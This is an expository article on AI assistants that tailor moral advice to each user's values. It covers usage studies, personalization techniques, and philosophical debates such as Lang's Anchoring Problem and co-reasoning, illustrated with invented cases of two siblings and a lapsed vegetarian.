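# Moral advice from AI assistants tailored to each user's own values

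## Why one assistant for everyone is a worry, and what tailoring its advice means

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are programs that answer questions in ordinary language. Each runs on a large language model (LLM), a neural network that a company trains on a vast body of text and then adjusts, partly using people's ratings of sample answers. People ask these assistants about tax forms and computer code, but also about what they ought to do, such as whether to leave a partner, report a colleague or take in an ailing parent. Because a few companies supply the most popular assistants, much of the moral advice that people receive may come to reflect the few sets of values that those companies train into them.

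One proposed remedy is tailored moral advice, which is advice about what one ought to do that fits the values of the person asking or of their community. The alternative is a generic adviser, which applies the same values to every user, whether those values come from training or from a creed someone chose. The dispute is partly philosophical, about whether advice that varies with the asker implies that morality varies too, and partly about how such advice affects people.

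### How people put personal questions to assistants

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled one million conversations with its assistant Claude from March and April 2026 and reduced them to about 639,000 from distinct users. An automatic classifier identified about 38,000 of these (6%) in which people asked what they should do in their personal lives. Of those, 27% were about health, 26% work, 12% relationships and 11% money. Ethics was a separate, smaller category, but its size understates the moral content, because questions counted under other headings, such as whether to leave a marriage or lend money to a brother, also raise moral issues.

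How people phrase such questions matters as much as how often they ask. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) distinguish requests that hand a judgment to the assistant from requests that leave it with the user. They call the first kind "oracle" use, after the oracles people once consulted about journeys and marriages, and find the contrast in four kinds of task.

| Task | Oracle request | Request that leaves the judgment to the user |
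|---|---|---|
| Understanding oneself or others | Does this text mean she is upset? | What are a few ways to read this text? |
| Judging right and wrong, or what is appropriate | Was my manager unfair to criticize me? | What might affect whether the criticism was fair? |
| Choosing an action | What should my fitness goals be? | What are some ways to find fitness goals? |
| Writing to someone | Write a text telling her I can't come | Here is my draft, make it warmer |

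The researchers had an LLM sort real prompts into these eight types and checked its labels against those of two human annotators. They applied it to about 68,000 public prompts from WildChat (February 2023 to May 2024) and ThoughtTrace (2026). Only 18% of the WildChat prompts and 38% of those from ThoughtTrace fell under any of the eight types. Among these, people who wanted to understand someone or judge conduct made an oracle request more than 90% of the time, compared with slightly less than half the time for people choosing an action.

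The evidence that oracle use is growing comes mainly from 52 volunteers, who donated 140,834 messages sent between December 2022 and August 2026. Oracle requests made up a steadily growing share of their personal questions (the correlation with time was 0.80). This trend needs some caution, partly because the earliest three-month period holds 82 messages from three people, while the latest holds 23,714 from all 52. As a share of all messages, oracle requests rose from 7.3% to 13.0%, but the rise was not statistically significant. The volunteers already used assistants regularly for personal matters, and the models changed over those years along with the users.

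Only 12 of the 52 volunteers correctly named their most frequent type of request. Asking the assistant to decide was the most common type in their logs, though they had estimated it would be fourth. When Cheng and colleagues asked how they would like an assistant to respond, only six leaned toward being told what to do, while 22 leaned toward help in reaching their own conclusion and 24 wanted an equal balance.

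In a separate experiment, 520 participants discussed a pending decision either with a declared AI or with a model they believed was another person. Oracle requests made up 20.0% of messages to the declared AI and 11.1% of messages to the supposed human. The two groups did not differ significantly in their opening messages, sent before the partner had replied, so some of the gap may come from how the partner talked rather than from what people expect of a machine. All of these figures describe what people ask for, not how often they act on the answer.

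### The homogenization argument

Homogenization here means that the range of moral views in a population narrows because many people take advice from the same source. The argument for worrying about it has four premises.

1. A few models answer most of the personal and moral questions that people put to assistants.
2. Those models have similar defaults. Unless a user supplies some reason to do otherwise, they give much the same advice to whoever asks.
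3. Very many people, with differing moral views, ask them.
4. The advice has real influence, so that at least some of these people end up closer to the assistant's position than they were.

The population's moral views therefore become more alike. Cheng and colleagues, who put the number of people using conversational AI at more than a billion a month, make this argument briefly and add that the companies behind the models gain disproportionate influence over people's values. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) argues more generally that a few dominant commercial platforms narrow how people write and reason as well as what they think.

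A small calculation shows how the premises work together. If each person's view on a moral question is a point on a line, and each piece of advice moves people a tenth of the way toward the point the assistant favors, then two people who start ten units apart will be nine apart after one round of advice and about three and a half apart after ten, although no single answer moved either of them much. Real influence will be less even and may fade between questions, but the calculation explains why someone can think each conversation is harmless and still worry about their combined effect.

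The premise that assistants have similar defaults is the easiest to contest. Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Growth First, Care Second?*, found that models from three companies all favored growth over connection when they chose between options in real dilemmas. But *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026) cites work by Sachdeva and van Nuenen that found low agreement between models on everyday dilemmas. Both findings can be true, since models may share a general tendency and still disagree on particular cases. If the disagreement is the larger effect, people's views would cluster around several popular models, and the population would keep more of its moral diversity.

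The argument also depends on an unstated assumption that a variety of moral views is worth keeping. Yet few people regret that opinion has converged on the view that slavery is wrong. People who raise this worry therefore have to believe either that many moral questions have more than one defensible answer, or that a society finds its mistakes more easily when its members disagree, or at least that a handful of companies should not be the ones to bring about moral agreement.

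If an assistant points each person toward that person's own values, it no longer has a common default toward which everyone drifts. Whether real tailoring does this depends on how finely it distinguishes between people. Susan Schneider, who directs the Center for the Future of Mind, AI, and Society at Florida Atlantic University, argues in *AI Already Knows Us Too Well* (Nautilus, 2025) that chatbots that adapt to personality funnel similar users toward the same conclusions, while each user feels the conclusion is their own. This is a suspicion, based on transcripts that worried users sent her. If she is right, people of one type would move closer together in their views, while the types would stay as far apart as before.

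### Ana and Ben

Suppose two siblings, Ana and Ben, have a father who can no longer manage alone. Ana lives and works in another city. Ben thinks she must move home to care for their father, but Ana disagrees. She values independence, both her own and other people's, while Ben values filial duty, the duty children owe their parents. Each describes the situation to the same assistant and asks whether Ana ought to move.

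A generic adviser gives both siblings the same answer. It says that their father's needs and the life Ana has built both matter, so she should come home for part of each month while Ben and a paid carer cover the rest.

An adviser that tailors its advice answers Ana differently. It tells her that, given how much she values running her own life, she should stay where she is, pay a share of the carer's wages, visit when she can, and tell Ben plainly that she is not going to move. It tells Ben that, given what he believes children owe their parents, Ana should come home. It adds that he has the same duty, so he cannot ask this of her without taking on a comparable share himself.

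The siblings now have opposite verdicts from the same assistant, and each can cite it against the other. Ana asked about her own conduct, but Ben was asking about hers, so advice fitted to his values oddly judges her by a standard she rejects. Much moral advice is about someone else's conduct, because people often ask what a spouse, a friend or an employer owes them.

### How an assistant comes to fit its advice to a user

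A language model writes one word (more exactly, one fragment of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next word, given the words so far. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, describe tailoring as the addition of one more condition:

- without tailoring: p(next word | words so far)
- with tailoring: p(next word | words so far, user)

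The ways to supply that extra condition differ in who writes the information and whether the user can see it.

An assistant can tailor its advice to values the user states in the conversation. Suppose Ana types that her independence matters a great deal to her. That sentence becomes part of the model's input, so the model can use it directly in its answer. The effect ends with the conversation unless the product stores what she wrote.

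**Custom instructions** are a standing note that the user writes and the product places at the start of every new conversation. Ben might write that he is religious and wants advice that respects his obligations to his family. The note then also affects the answers he gets about careers and holidays, including answers to questions he did not have in mind when he wrote it.

A **stored user profile** is a summary of facts about the user that the product adds to the model's input before it answers. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) built such profiles for a five-day study of relationship advice. Participants took a median of 26 minutes to fill in a survey on their circumstances, life events, hobbies and psychological traits. A model then turned the answers into a plain-language description, so that a score for "need for cognition" became "likes mental challenges". This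 description went into the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's first message. The model can then adjust its advice to traits the user has not mentioned that day, based on a description the user did not write.

**Retrieved past conversations.** The simplest memory is a running summary. In another arm of the same study, Akbulut and colleagues each day updated a summary of each participant's earlier sessions and placed it in the next day's system prompt. Larger systems search past conversations instead. The method in *Learning User-Aware Recall* (2026) extracts single facts from old conversations, merges related ones, and condenses lasting preferences and relationships into a profile. When the user asks a new question, the system ranks the stored material by its relevance to both the question and the profile. Ana's question about her father might then retrieve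 a remark from the spring about a promotion she had fought for, and the assistant would consider the promotion in its answer, though Ana might not know why.

**Training on one person's or one group's data.** The methods above change only the model's input, whereas fine-tuning, a further round of training, changes the numbers inside the model. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Leqi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on ratings of model answers that 1,500 people in 75 countries had given earlier. For one model they pooled everyone's ratings. For another they also learned a short numerical code for each person, e = V · w, where V is a bank of components shared by all users and w is that person's mix of them. The code is placed before the prompt, and training adjusts both the code and the model to make the answers the person preferred more probable than the ones they rejected. Two years later, 530 of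 the raters returned and compared the models without knowing which was which. They liked both fine-tuned models better than a model with a profile in its prompt, but the individual codes added only a little to the benefit of the pooled ratings. The ratings measured how much people liked answers on all sorts of topics, so the study doesn't establish how well either method would capture a person's moral values. Fine-tuning can also produce one adviser for a whole group, such as a congregation, by training on its members' ratings or writings.

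According to Kirk and colleagues in *PRISM-X*, most deployed products tailor their answers through the system prompt. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) lists ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude among the systems that now keep a memory across sessions. Assistants may already tailor some moral advice without anyone having decided that they should, because a memory meant to save a user from repeating herself is also available when she asks a moral question, such as what she owes her father.

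If an assistant builds a user's profile from her chat history, she doesn't have to consider what she values, as she would when writing an instruction. The profile may also record what she does rather than what she believes in. Participants in *PRISM-X* viewed methods that ask people for their preferences more favorably than methods that infer them.

### Generic, tailored and bounded advice in notation

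Let A be the set of answers that an assistant could give to a question, and let r(u, a) be the rating that answer a gets by the values of user u. "Argmax" means the answer for which the quantity after it is largest. With N users, the three policies are:

- Generic: argmax over a in A of (1/N) Σᵤ r(u, a)
- Tailored: argmax over a in A of r(u, a)
- Bounded: argmax over a in P of r(u, a), where P is the part of A that the rules permit

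The generic formula averages over all users, so everyone gets the same answer. Some invented ratings out of ten show the difference.

| Answer | By Ana's values | By Ben's values | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana stays away and helps from a distance | 9 | 1 | 5 |
| Ana comes home for part of each month | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Ana moves home | 1 | 9 | 5 |

The generic adviser picks the middle answer, which neither sibling rates highest, while the tailored adviser gives each of them an answer they rate nine. But the generic adviser does not always pick a compromise. If two users in three share Ana's values, staying away averages 6.3 and the compromise still averages 6, so the generic adviser gives Ben the answer he rates lowest. Chen and colleagues found that models favor growth over connection, which suggests that a real generic answer might lean in this direction.

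The formula makes real generic advisers look more representative than they are, because no company averages over all its users. Kirk and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that the feedback used in training typically came from fewer than 100 people, who followed guidelines that a few developers had written. An adviser built on a chosen creed ranks answers by that creed alone, without averaging.

The formula for tailored advice does not specify where r comes from. It could reflect the values Ana states, the values her behavior suggests, or the values of the person she wishes to become. An assistant that maximizes one of these may do poorly on the others.

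Bounded personalization is tailoring within limits that no user can change. Suppose Ben's sense of duty is so strong that, by his values, the best plan is to exaggerate their father's illness until Ana gives in. A tailored adviser would recommend the lie. If P excludes deceiving people about a parent's health, a bounded adviser would recommend the best remaining plan. Kirk and colleagues propose setting these limits in layers. The law rules some things out for everybody, such as incitement to genocide, each company adds further restrictions, and users are free within what is left. Bounded advice is hard to distinguish from tailored advice when P contains nearly every answer. When P contains only one, every user gets the same answer, as they would from a generic adviser.

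### Tone, facts, values and verdict

People who argue about tailoring often have different things in mind, because an assistant can adapt at least four parts of its advice.

Tone is the least contentious thing to tailor. Ana may want two blunt sentences and Ben a gentle page, but both can get the same advice. Tailoring to the facts means taking account of the user's circumstances, such as how far away Ana lives, what leave her employer allows, and whether her father wants her there at all. A generic adviser, which applies the same values to everyone, can do this too, and may give different advice to a daughter with savings than to a daughter with debts. So different verdicts for two users don't by themselves show that the assistant applied different values.

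When an assistant tailors its advice to each user's values, it keeps the facts the same but changes how much each value counts. Independence counts for more in its answer to Ana, and filial duty counts for more in its answer to Ben. This usually changes the verdict, but an assistant can also tailor the verdict directly, by working out which conclusion the user hopes for and supplying reasons for it. The difference is easy to miss when people want what their values recommend, as both siblings do here. Suppose instead that Ana believed as firmly as Ben that children must care for their parents in person, but still hoped to be told she could stay away. An assistant that tailored its advice to her values would tell her to go home, while one that tailored the verdict to her hopes would tell her she could stay away, and she might well rate that advice higher.

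## The case for advice based on the user's own values

The case for tailoring began as a reply to skeptics who held that nobody could use technology to improve people's moral conduct, because people can't agree on what right conduct is. Savulescu and Maslen (2015), in *Moral enhancement and artificial intelligence*, answered that software could work from each person's own values, which would make agreement unnecessary. They argued that this would preserve the variety of moral views and increase people's autonomy by helping them overcome their psychological limits. The Oxford philosophers Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu then developed the idea into the "artificial moral advisor". *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor*, which describes an attempt to build such a system, treats their version as the foundational model.

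### An ideal observer with the user's values

Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, start from how people fall short of standards they already accept. For example, someone who cares about the environment may have an empty cup to throw away but not know what it is made of or where the contents of the bin will go. A shopper who wants eggs from free-range hens but has no time to check relies on the picture on the box.

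People fall short of their own values for several reasons. They may miss relevant information or misjudge it. For example, fear of an outcome can make it seem more likely than it is. They may also make judgments that contradict principles they consciously hold, as a committed egalitarian does when swayed by racist intuitions. Others know what they think best but are too aggressive or weak-willed to do it. None of these people needs different values, so an AI system could help them by working from the values they already have.

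The proposed system works much like an app that finds a cheap restaurant nearby. It gathers facts about the user's surroundings, sorts them by the user's criteria and returns a result. If the user adds that she won't eat meat from intensive farms, the system handles this moral criterion in the same way as the others. Most people have no moral theory to enter, so the system would ask what they consider appropriate in various circumstances, work out rules from their answers and store the rules for next time. It could also return several options, ranked by how well each meets the user's standards.

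Ana could put the question about her father to such a system. She would enter how much she values her independence and his welfare. The system would find out what carers charge, how his illness is likely to progress and how often she could travel, and then work out which arrangement best meets her criteria. Her guilt after a bad phone call would not affect the answer.

Giubilini and Savulescu model their adviser on the "ideal observer" of the philosopher Roderick Firth, who proposed in 1952 that a moral statement is, roughly, a statement about how such an observer would react. Firth's observer knows every non-moral fact and can keep them all in mind at once. It is impartial, dispassionate and consistent, and is otherwise like an ordinary person. The artificial adviser is also impartial, dispassionate and consistent, but it can't draw on every fact, so it selects the relevant ones according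 to the user's values.

It also differs from Firth's observer because its verdicts refer to a particular person's views. Any statement it makes that "you ought to do x" can be restated as "if these are your principles, then you ought to do x". This conditional advice does not endorse the principles. Giubilini and Savulescu reject moral relativism and describe an adviser that starts from each user's code as a first practical step away from it.

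A panel of moral experts would limit what the user can enter by building in basic filters, so that the system never recommends killing or stealing, for instance. Giubilini and Savulescu accept that it would then be useless in the rare cases where killing or stealing is right. These filters make their adviser an early example of bounded personalization. They also imagine that it could come preset with a particular creed, such as a Catholic version for people who want to be good Catholics but don't know what that requires in a given case. Such a person's adviser would be generic, but he would have chosen it based on his own values.

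Liu, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Moral Advisors*, object that no panel can write the filters without taking sides. A rule against racial discrimination could block a user who wants to favor minority-owned businesses, and a rule against violence gives the wrong answer to someone who could tackle an armed attacker. Their larger objection is that people can't supply the values the system needs. Psychologists have found that the same person judges the same harm differently depending on how it is described, or whether it came from an act or an omission. Liu and colleagues conclude that people are never free of such influences, so they can never enter their true values. At best, the system would receive a "transient and noisy snapshot" of those values, along with the biases it was supposed to remove.

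They also recall the young man in Jean-Paul Sartre's lecture on existentialism, who can't decide whether to go to war or stay with his mother. If he asks a priest for advice, he already has some idea of what the priest will say, so he partly makes the decision by choosing whom to ask. Similarly, Ana largely makes her own decision when she chooses whether to type "independence" before or after "my father's welfare".

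The psychological evidence counts against treating a user's first declaration as final, but it doesn't show that people have no values that a system could get right or wrong. Someone who learns that she judged a case differently because of its wording will often think she made a mistake, which she can only think if some of her standards are more stable than her judgments of particular cases. Giubilini and Savulescu expect the declared criteria to change with use. In their example, the system tells a user who has declared himself a utilitarian (someone who thinks he should do whatever produces the most good overall) to give most of his income to charity. He may decide that he should give more, or he may conclude that the theory asks too much and adopt a milder one that requires him to help only when it takes little sacrifice. But as they describe it, the user has to notice that his values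 have changed and enter the new ones.

### Inferring values from a person's record

Giubilini and Savulescu returned to this weakness with three co-authors in *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* (Giubilini, Porsdam Mann et al., 2024). They describe the earlier adviser as static because it works from whatever the user last entered and can't follow gradual changes in her values. They propose a language model fine-tuned on one person's record, which they call iSAGE (individualized System for Applied Guidance in Ethics). The user would choose the material, which might include her reflections on ethical topics, social media posts, answers to questionnaires and conversations about moral dilemmas. It could also include her behavior, from which the model would infer her preferences the way shopping sites do from clicks.

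The proposal depends on the view, which Giubilini and colleagues draw on, that people learn at least some of their values by inference from what they have chosen and felt, rather than by looking inward. A close friend with the same evidence may therefore notice a pattern before they do. People also form some values by making choices. An adviser with a long record of a person's choices and feelings could thus tell her something about herself that she would not have put on a form.

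The system would typically use the user's past choices to describe which values she ranks above others and what she would therefore probably choose. It would state its confidence and its reasons so that she could reject the description. It could also point out where her conduct departs from her stated values. Giubilini and colleagues imagine Alex, a woman who cares deeply about family but has taken a job with long hours and frequent travel. The system sees from her calendar and email that she is visiting her parents less often, and it suggests video calls. It also tells her that over the past year family has become a less dominant value for her than career.

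This last inference is doubtful. A calendar records how Alex spends her time, which depends on her employer's demands and her rent as well as her values. She may have taken the job to pay for her parents' care. The same record would then reflect a stronger attachment to family, and the system could find this out only by asking her. The tests that Giubilini and colleagues cite in support concern simpler tasks. In one, language models judged users' preferences from short descriptions of the users, and were over 80% accurate when they reported high confidence. Giubilini and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had tested such a system for moral guidance.

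Predicting a choice is also different from recommending it. A person who has avoided every quarrel for ten years will probably avoid the next one, but this doesn't show that she should. Turning the prediction into advice requires assuming either that she ought to go on as before or that she wants to change. Giubilini and colleagues have the second possibility in mind, because they want the system to help people reflect on who they wish to be. They also recognize that its descriptions could do harm, since an environmentalist who learns how far she has fallen short of her ideals might give them up. A system that uses both a person's stated values and a record of her behavior needs some way to decide between them when they conflict.

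### Three arguments for tailoring, and how well they hold up

Benjamin Lang, also a philosopher at Oxford, argues that tailored advisers would be worth having if someone could solve that problem, and then takes it up himself. In *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, Lang (2025) compares tailored advisers with generic ones built on a creed, such as Peter Singer's utilitarianism, Calvinism or Stoicism.

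**Users don't have to accept a moral theory before they start.** A person has little reason to consult a Calvinist adviser unless he is already inclined to Calvinism, and it would be odd to adopt an adviser that ignored what he believes. Lang calls this a bootstrapping problem. A tailored adviser avoids it because it starts with no commitment to any particular moral theory. It also suits the many people who value several things, such as happiness, friendship and keeping promises, and weigh them in their own way. Even a devoted follower of a philosopher will disagree with him on some points, and a tailored adviser could take those disagreements into account.

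This counts against advisers openly based on a particular creed, but most people who ask an assistant for advice already had it for other purposes, so they don't face the choice that Lang describes. For those who do, a tailored adviser settles where to start but not whether the advice is any good. Lang concedes this when he considers the objection that tailored advice has doubtful value as moral evidence. His adviser would give the user only the advice she would give herself if she were more like the person she wishes to be. That is evidence about what is right only if she has independent reason to trust the values she aspires to. A Calvinist adviser at least makes claims about what is right, which she could be wrong to reject.

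**A moral dilemma depends partly on who faces it.** Lang takes this point from the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who holds that the force of an ethical claim depends partly on the life history of the person making it. General remarks about autonomy are little help to someone deciding on a dying parent's treatment, or choosing between philosophy, law and botany as a career. Some of these decisions are what Ruth Chang calls hard choices, in which the options are neither better, worse nor equal, so the person has to commit to one. Lang doesn't think an adviser should make such a choice for anyone. But an adviser that knows the user could help her see whether she faces a hard choice, remind her of past commitments, and explain what each option would mean for her.

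Much of this help comes from tailoring advice to facts, which a generic adviser can do as well. If Ana's choice is hard in Chang's sense, her values don't rank the options, and a more exact model of those values won't either. The remaining argument is that people weigh the same considerations differently, and someone who must live with a decision has some claim to make it by her own weights. That is a good reason to answer Ana by her own values, but it doesn't support answering Ben by his, because in Sparrow's terms the dilemma is Ana's. So the argument supports tailoring advice to the values of the person who has to act, even when someone else is asking.

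**A tailored adviser can adapt as the user grows.** An adviser built on utilitarianism will keep the same theory over time, so a user who begins to doubt it will get only defenses of it. Lang thinks this could stifle her development. A tailored adviser can update its model of her and give her reasons that already matter to her.

Lang assumes that designers never change the generic adviser after building it. Companies do revise their general-purpose assistants, though not to follow any one user's growth. His argument also overlooks how often people change because they meet someone who won't adapt to them. In Giubilini and Savulescu's example, the user abandons strict utilitarianism because the system keeps applying it and tells him to give his money away. If it had softened its advice when he first showed reluctance, he might never have examined the theory. Changing with a user is an advantage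 in an adviser only when she is growing. If she is making excuses or has just had a bad week, the adviser would do better to hold her to what she said before.

### The Anchoring Problem

Lang calls an adviser's choice between adjusting to the user's current values and aspirations and holding on to the ones she started with the "Anchoring Problem". An adviser that adjusts "chases the horizon", and one that holds on "drops anchor". Lang's adviser has to make this choice during conversations, so its designers must decide beforehand how it will choose.

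The adviser first collects information about the user from questionnaires, interviews and perhaps her online behavior. Lang recommends combining what users report with data on their behavior, since people deceive themselves and data can be misread. The adviser then uses this information to build two models, one of the user as she is now, which Lang calls a digital duplicate, and one of her aspirational self, the person she wishes to become. When she asks a question, the adviser compares the two models and gives the answer it predicts will most likely narrow the gap between them. It never has to choose between the two selves, because it always starts from the present self and aims for the aspirational one.

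A person's goal may be hard to identify because her idea of who she wants to be is often incomplete, romanticized or contradictory, and it changes over time. That idea also includes views about how to get there. Someone who hopes to lose twenty pounds by Christmas through diet and exercise doesn't want to lose them in a month by whatever means work, and an adviser that pushed her toward the faster loss would have misunderstood her aspiration.

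Lang's main example is a lapsed vegetarian who is staying with a generous host. The host offers her a meat dish, and she asks the adviser whether to eat it. The duplicate shows someone who has gone back to eating meat, but the model of her aspirational self shows a vegetarian, so the adviser suggests that she politely decline. She replies that this isn't her and that she doesn't want to be that person. Her objection is that the adviser has described her incorrectly, not that it should put her present wishes ahead of her aspirations. If she and the adviser have understood each other, Lang sees three possible explanations for their disagreement.

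| Explanation | State of the adviser's models | What she might say | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad model | They never described her | I only ever wanted to think more about what I eat | Correct the models |
| Real change of mind | They were right but are out of date | I no longer think that eating meat is wrong | Update the models |
| Weakness of will or self-ignorance | They are right, but she denies it | Either of the above | Keep the models for now and question the denial |

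If she is truthful and knows herself well, "I never objected to meat" means that the assistant's model of her values was wrong, and "I no longer object to meat" means that she has changed her mind. But someone who has given in to temptation, or who doesn't know her own mind, says the same things. She finds the stew hard to refuse, and it is more comfortable to decide that she has no objection to meat than to admit that she is breaking her own rule. An adviser that always defers to her will help her avoid admitting this, while one that never defers will keep treating her as a vegetarian after she has sincerely stopped being one.

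Lang tells these cases apart using a distinction from the philosopher Agnes Callard's book *Aspiration* (2018) between two ways a person's values can conflict. A visitor with one day in a town may want both to hike and to hear the orchestra. She can't do both, but her love of music doesn't oppose her love of hills, and she can decide which to do by deliberating. Callard calls this an extrinsic conflict. In an intrinsic conflict, the desires oppose each other directly, so the person can't see the situation both ways at once. The taste of the stew is no reason at all for the vegetarian to eat it when she thinks as a vegetarian, but it is plainly a reason when she thinks as someone who enjoys meat. She can't settle the matter by deliberating, because she would have to deliberate from inside one view or the other.

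On this account, weakness of will occurs only in intrinsic conflicts. One of the two perspectives is dominant, meaning the person endorses it when she reflects, but she acts on a reason that belongs to the other. Callard's aspirant, by contrast, is trying to acquire a value she doesn't yet fully grasp, and she acts on reasons that will make complete sense to her only later. For example, she might take a music class because she hopes to come to love music.

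Lang draws two rules from this. If the conflict is extrinsic, the adviser can rule out weakness of will and help the user weigh her options. If it is intrinsic, the adviser should support the dominant perspective by default, though the user may challenge it. The default can't be absolute, because a perspective that is now subordinate may develop into a better one. Lang's example is Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery while believing this is wrong and feeling guilty about it. An adviser that backed Huck's considered judgment would have told him to turn Jim in.

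The default is also less helpful than it first appears. Under it, the adviser should side with the perspective that the user endorses on reflection, but the lapsed vegetarian claims that she has reflected and now endorses eating meat. The adviser can't apply this rule without already knowing whether her claim is true, which is what it was trying to find out.

### Co-reasoning

Lang's solution is co-reasoning, in which the adviser and the user work through the problem together. The adviser contributes its memory and its ability to find patterns, and the user her introspection and her experience of a life the adviser doesn't see. Lang places co-reasoning between an assistant that merely agrees with the user and one that decides for her. He names three norms for it but admits that he lacks the space to defend its rules in full.

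- **Consistency.** If a person held a value last month, both sides should expect her to hold it now unless something has changed.
- **Justification.** Each side owes the other reasons. The adviser must be able to say why it doubts her, and she must be able to say why it should accept that she has changed. She doesn't have to defend the new value itself.
- **Burden of proof.** The more abrupt, significant and poorly motivated a change seems, the more explanation the adviser may ask for before it updates its models.

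The adviser can decline to revise its picture of the user until the conversation supports a revision, but it can't forbid anything. It might ask the vegetarian whether she used to think eating meat was wrong, what she felt when the host brought out the dish, and whether she has kept other commitments that once seemed too demanding. If she says she has been reading about farming for months and now thinks what matters is how the animals live, the adviser should accept the change quickly, because it was gradual and has a clear motive. If all she can say is that it suddenly stopped mattering when she smelled the stew, the adviser has reason to press her.

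Probability helps to explain the burden of proof. Suppose, with invented numbers, that when someone disowns a value at the moment of temptation, there is one chance in five that she has really changed and four in five that her will has failed. Suppose also that a person who has changed says "I no longer believe it" nine times in ten, and a person making excuses says it six times in ten. After she says it, the chance that she has changed is

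(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.27.

Her statement raises the chance only from 20% to 27%, because people who have changed and people who are making excuses both tend to say it. If she repeats it a week later with no meat in sight, the chance rises to 77%, assuming that nine in ten of those who had changed would repeat it but only one in ten of those making excuses would. In this example, the adviser learns far more by waiting a week than by asking for better reasons at the table, since a clever person can find reasons whenever she wants them. Co-reasoning as Lang describes it relies heavily on argument, so it may be too easy on articulate users and too hard on people who change sincerely but can't explain why. He leaves open how to serve people with little self-insight or capacity for long discussion.

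Lang also treats feelings as evidence. Feeling that one has betrayed oneself suggests weakness of will, while feeling that the old value is now foreign suggests a real change. These signs are weak, as Lang recognizes when he returns to Huck. Someone who has left a strict religion may feel guilty about eating forbidden food for years after she stops believing it is wrong.

When the evidence doesn't settle the matter, Lang wants the adviser to leave its models as they are until it learns more. This is less cautious than it sounds, because the adviser will probably have to answer other questions in the meantime, and it will base those answers on the old values. Lang mentions the idea that existing values might deserve some protection simply because they came first, but sets it aside without discussion. In practice, his burden of proof gives them that protection, because a user must explain why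 her values have changed but never why they have stayed the same.

Lang has a better defense of co-reasoning against the charge that an adviser built from a person's past can only predict what she has to decide for herself. The charge comes from a debate about whether a person's values form a system, so that a model could work out her view of a new case from her views of old ones. The philosopher Matthieu Queloz had argued that they don't. *Against Personalized AI Moral Advisors* (Leuenberger 2025) applied the point to tailored advisers in particular, and Queloz (2025) replied that it reveals limits in generic advisers too. Lang grants that a person has to decide some of her aspirations herself and that no model can work them out. He thinks this rules out an adviser that tells the user what her values are, but not one that brings her the evidence and lets her decide. Callard's account supports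 him. If deliberation can't resolve an intrinsic conflict, the person has to resolve it by committing herself, and a mentor can encourage her but can't do it for her.

### Objections, and whether the adviser's own values return

An adviser that works from a user's own values could strengthen his resolve to pursue a repugnant aspiration. Lang's example is a sincere eugenicist who wants to eliminate disability, by force if necessary. One reply is that every technology has bad uses. Another is to exclude values that fall far outside accepted moral opinion, as commercial assistants already do when they refuse to help with a murder. Lang prefers to reply that co-reasoning exposes a person to scrutiny, and that bad values tend not to last under scrutiny, but he offers no evidence for this prediction. His norms test whether a person's values are consistent and whether he can explain how they have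 changed. A eugenicist who has believed the same thing for thirty years easily passes both tests, so only a limit that he can't remove could stop him.

A second worry is that the adviser may shape the values it claims to report. People tend to trust machines more than they should. A user who hears that she is at heart a family person may come to believe it and then become one. Lang suggests that the adviser stick to neutrally worded factual claims by default, and he points out that advertisers and relatives influence people's values too.

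Queloz (2025), in *Dropping Anchor in Rough Seas*, treats this as a problem of power. Co-reasoning gives the user and the adviser the same right to ask for reasons, but only the adviser has perfect recall. When a user disowns a value, the adviser can tell her that she felt differently on 132 earlier occasions. Lang (2025) accepts this description in his response, *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors*, but sees no problem with it. He argues that if thirty close friends told her the same thing, or if she read it in her own diary, she ought to find it hard to resist.

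He is right if the vegetarian says that she never cared about animals, since 132 contrary remarks are strong evidence against that. But if she says that she no longer cares, they are hardly evidence at all, because anyone who has just changed her mind will have a long record of thinking the opposite. Thirty friends would also have formed their impressions more or less separately, whereas many of the 132 remarks may be answers to the adviser's own questions. In either case, she may stop objecting when she hears the number, because people under pressure don't always notice which claim the evidence bears on.

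Lang thinks tailored advice can still leave people open to opinions other than their own. If a man wants to be a more attentive father, the adviser will probably send him back to his family, and their views will then influence his. Someone whose ideal is radical self-reliance may become isolated, but Lang blames the ideal for that, not the adviser.

In the first of his three arguments, Lang describes an adviser with no moral doctrine of its own. By the end of the paper he calls its neutrality "carefully qualified", and the adviser relies on several things that the user did not choose. It needs logic to notice contradictions and some standard of evidence to weigh what the user tells it. It also needs a theory of how people's values change, to tell growth from weakness of will. Lang considers letting users choose this theory too, but rejects the idea as self-defeating. If a user persuaded the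 adviser to adopt a new rule for accepting changes, the adviser would have relied on the old rule to approve replacing it.

That argument seems hasty. An adviser could let a user change its rule for accepting changes, provided that she satisfied the old rule first. Similarly, a club that requires a two-thirds majority can vote by that majority to decide everything by simple majority from then on, and few people would think the vote undermines itself. Designers may have good reasons to keep the adviser's rule fixed, such as protecting people from a decision made on a bad day, but they would then be making that choice for the user.

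In his response to Queloz, Lang compares these fixed commitments to what Ludwig Wittgenstein called hinges, propositions that people must leave undoubted to have an intelligible conversation. The comparison works for logic but much less well for Callard's theory of weakness of will, because other philosophers dispute the theory and most people can talk about their values without it. Lang seems to recognize the difference, because he suggests that companies could disclose the theory by advertising his adviser as "Callardian".

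The norms also favor some ways of living over others. They require stronger justification for more abrupt changes, so a sudden religious conversion faces a higher burden of proof than a slow loss of faith. The demand for consistency suits people who think a good life is coherent better than people who value spontaneity. Lang rules out an adviser that simply gives orders, even for a user who sincerely believes the adviser knows better than she does. Someone who thinks moral wisdom lies in obedience therefore can't have an adviser that fully respects her view.

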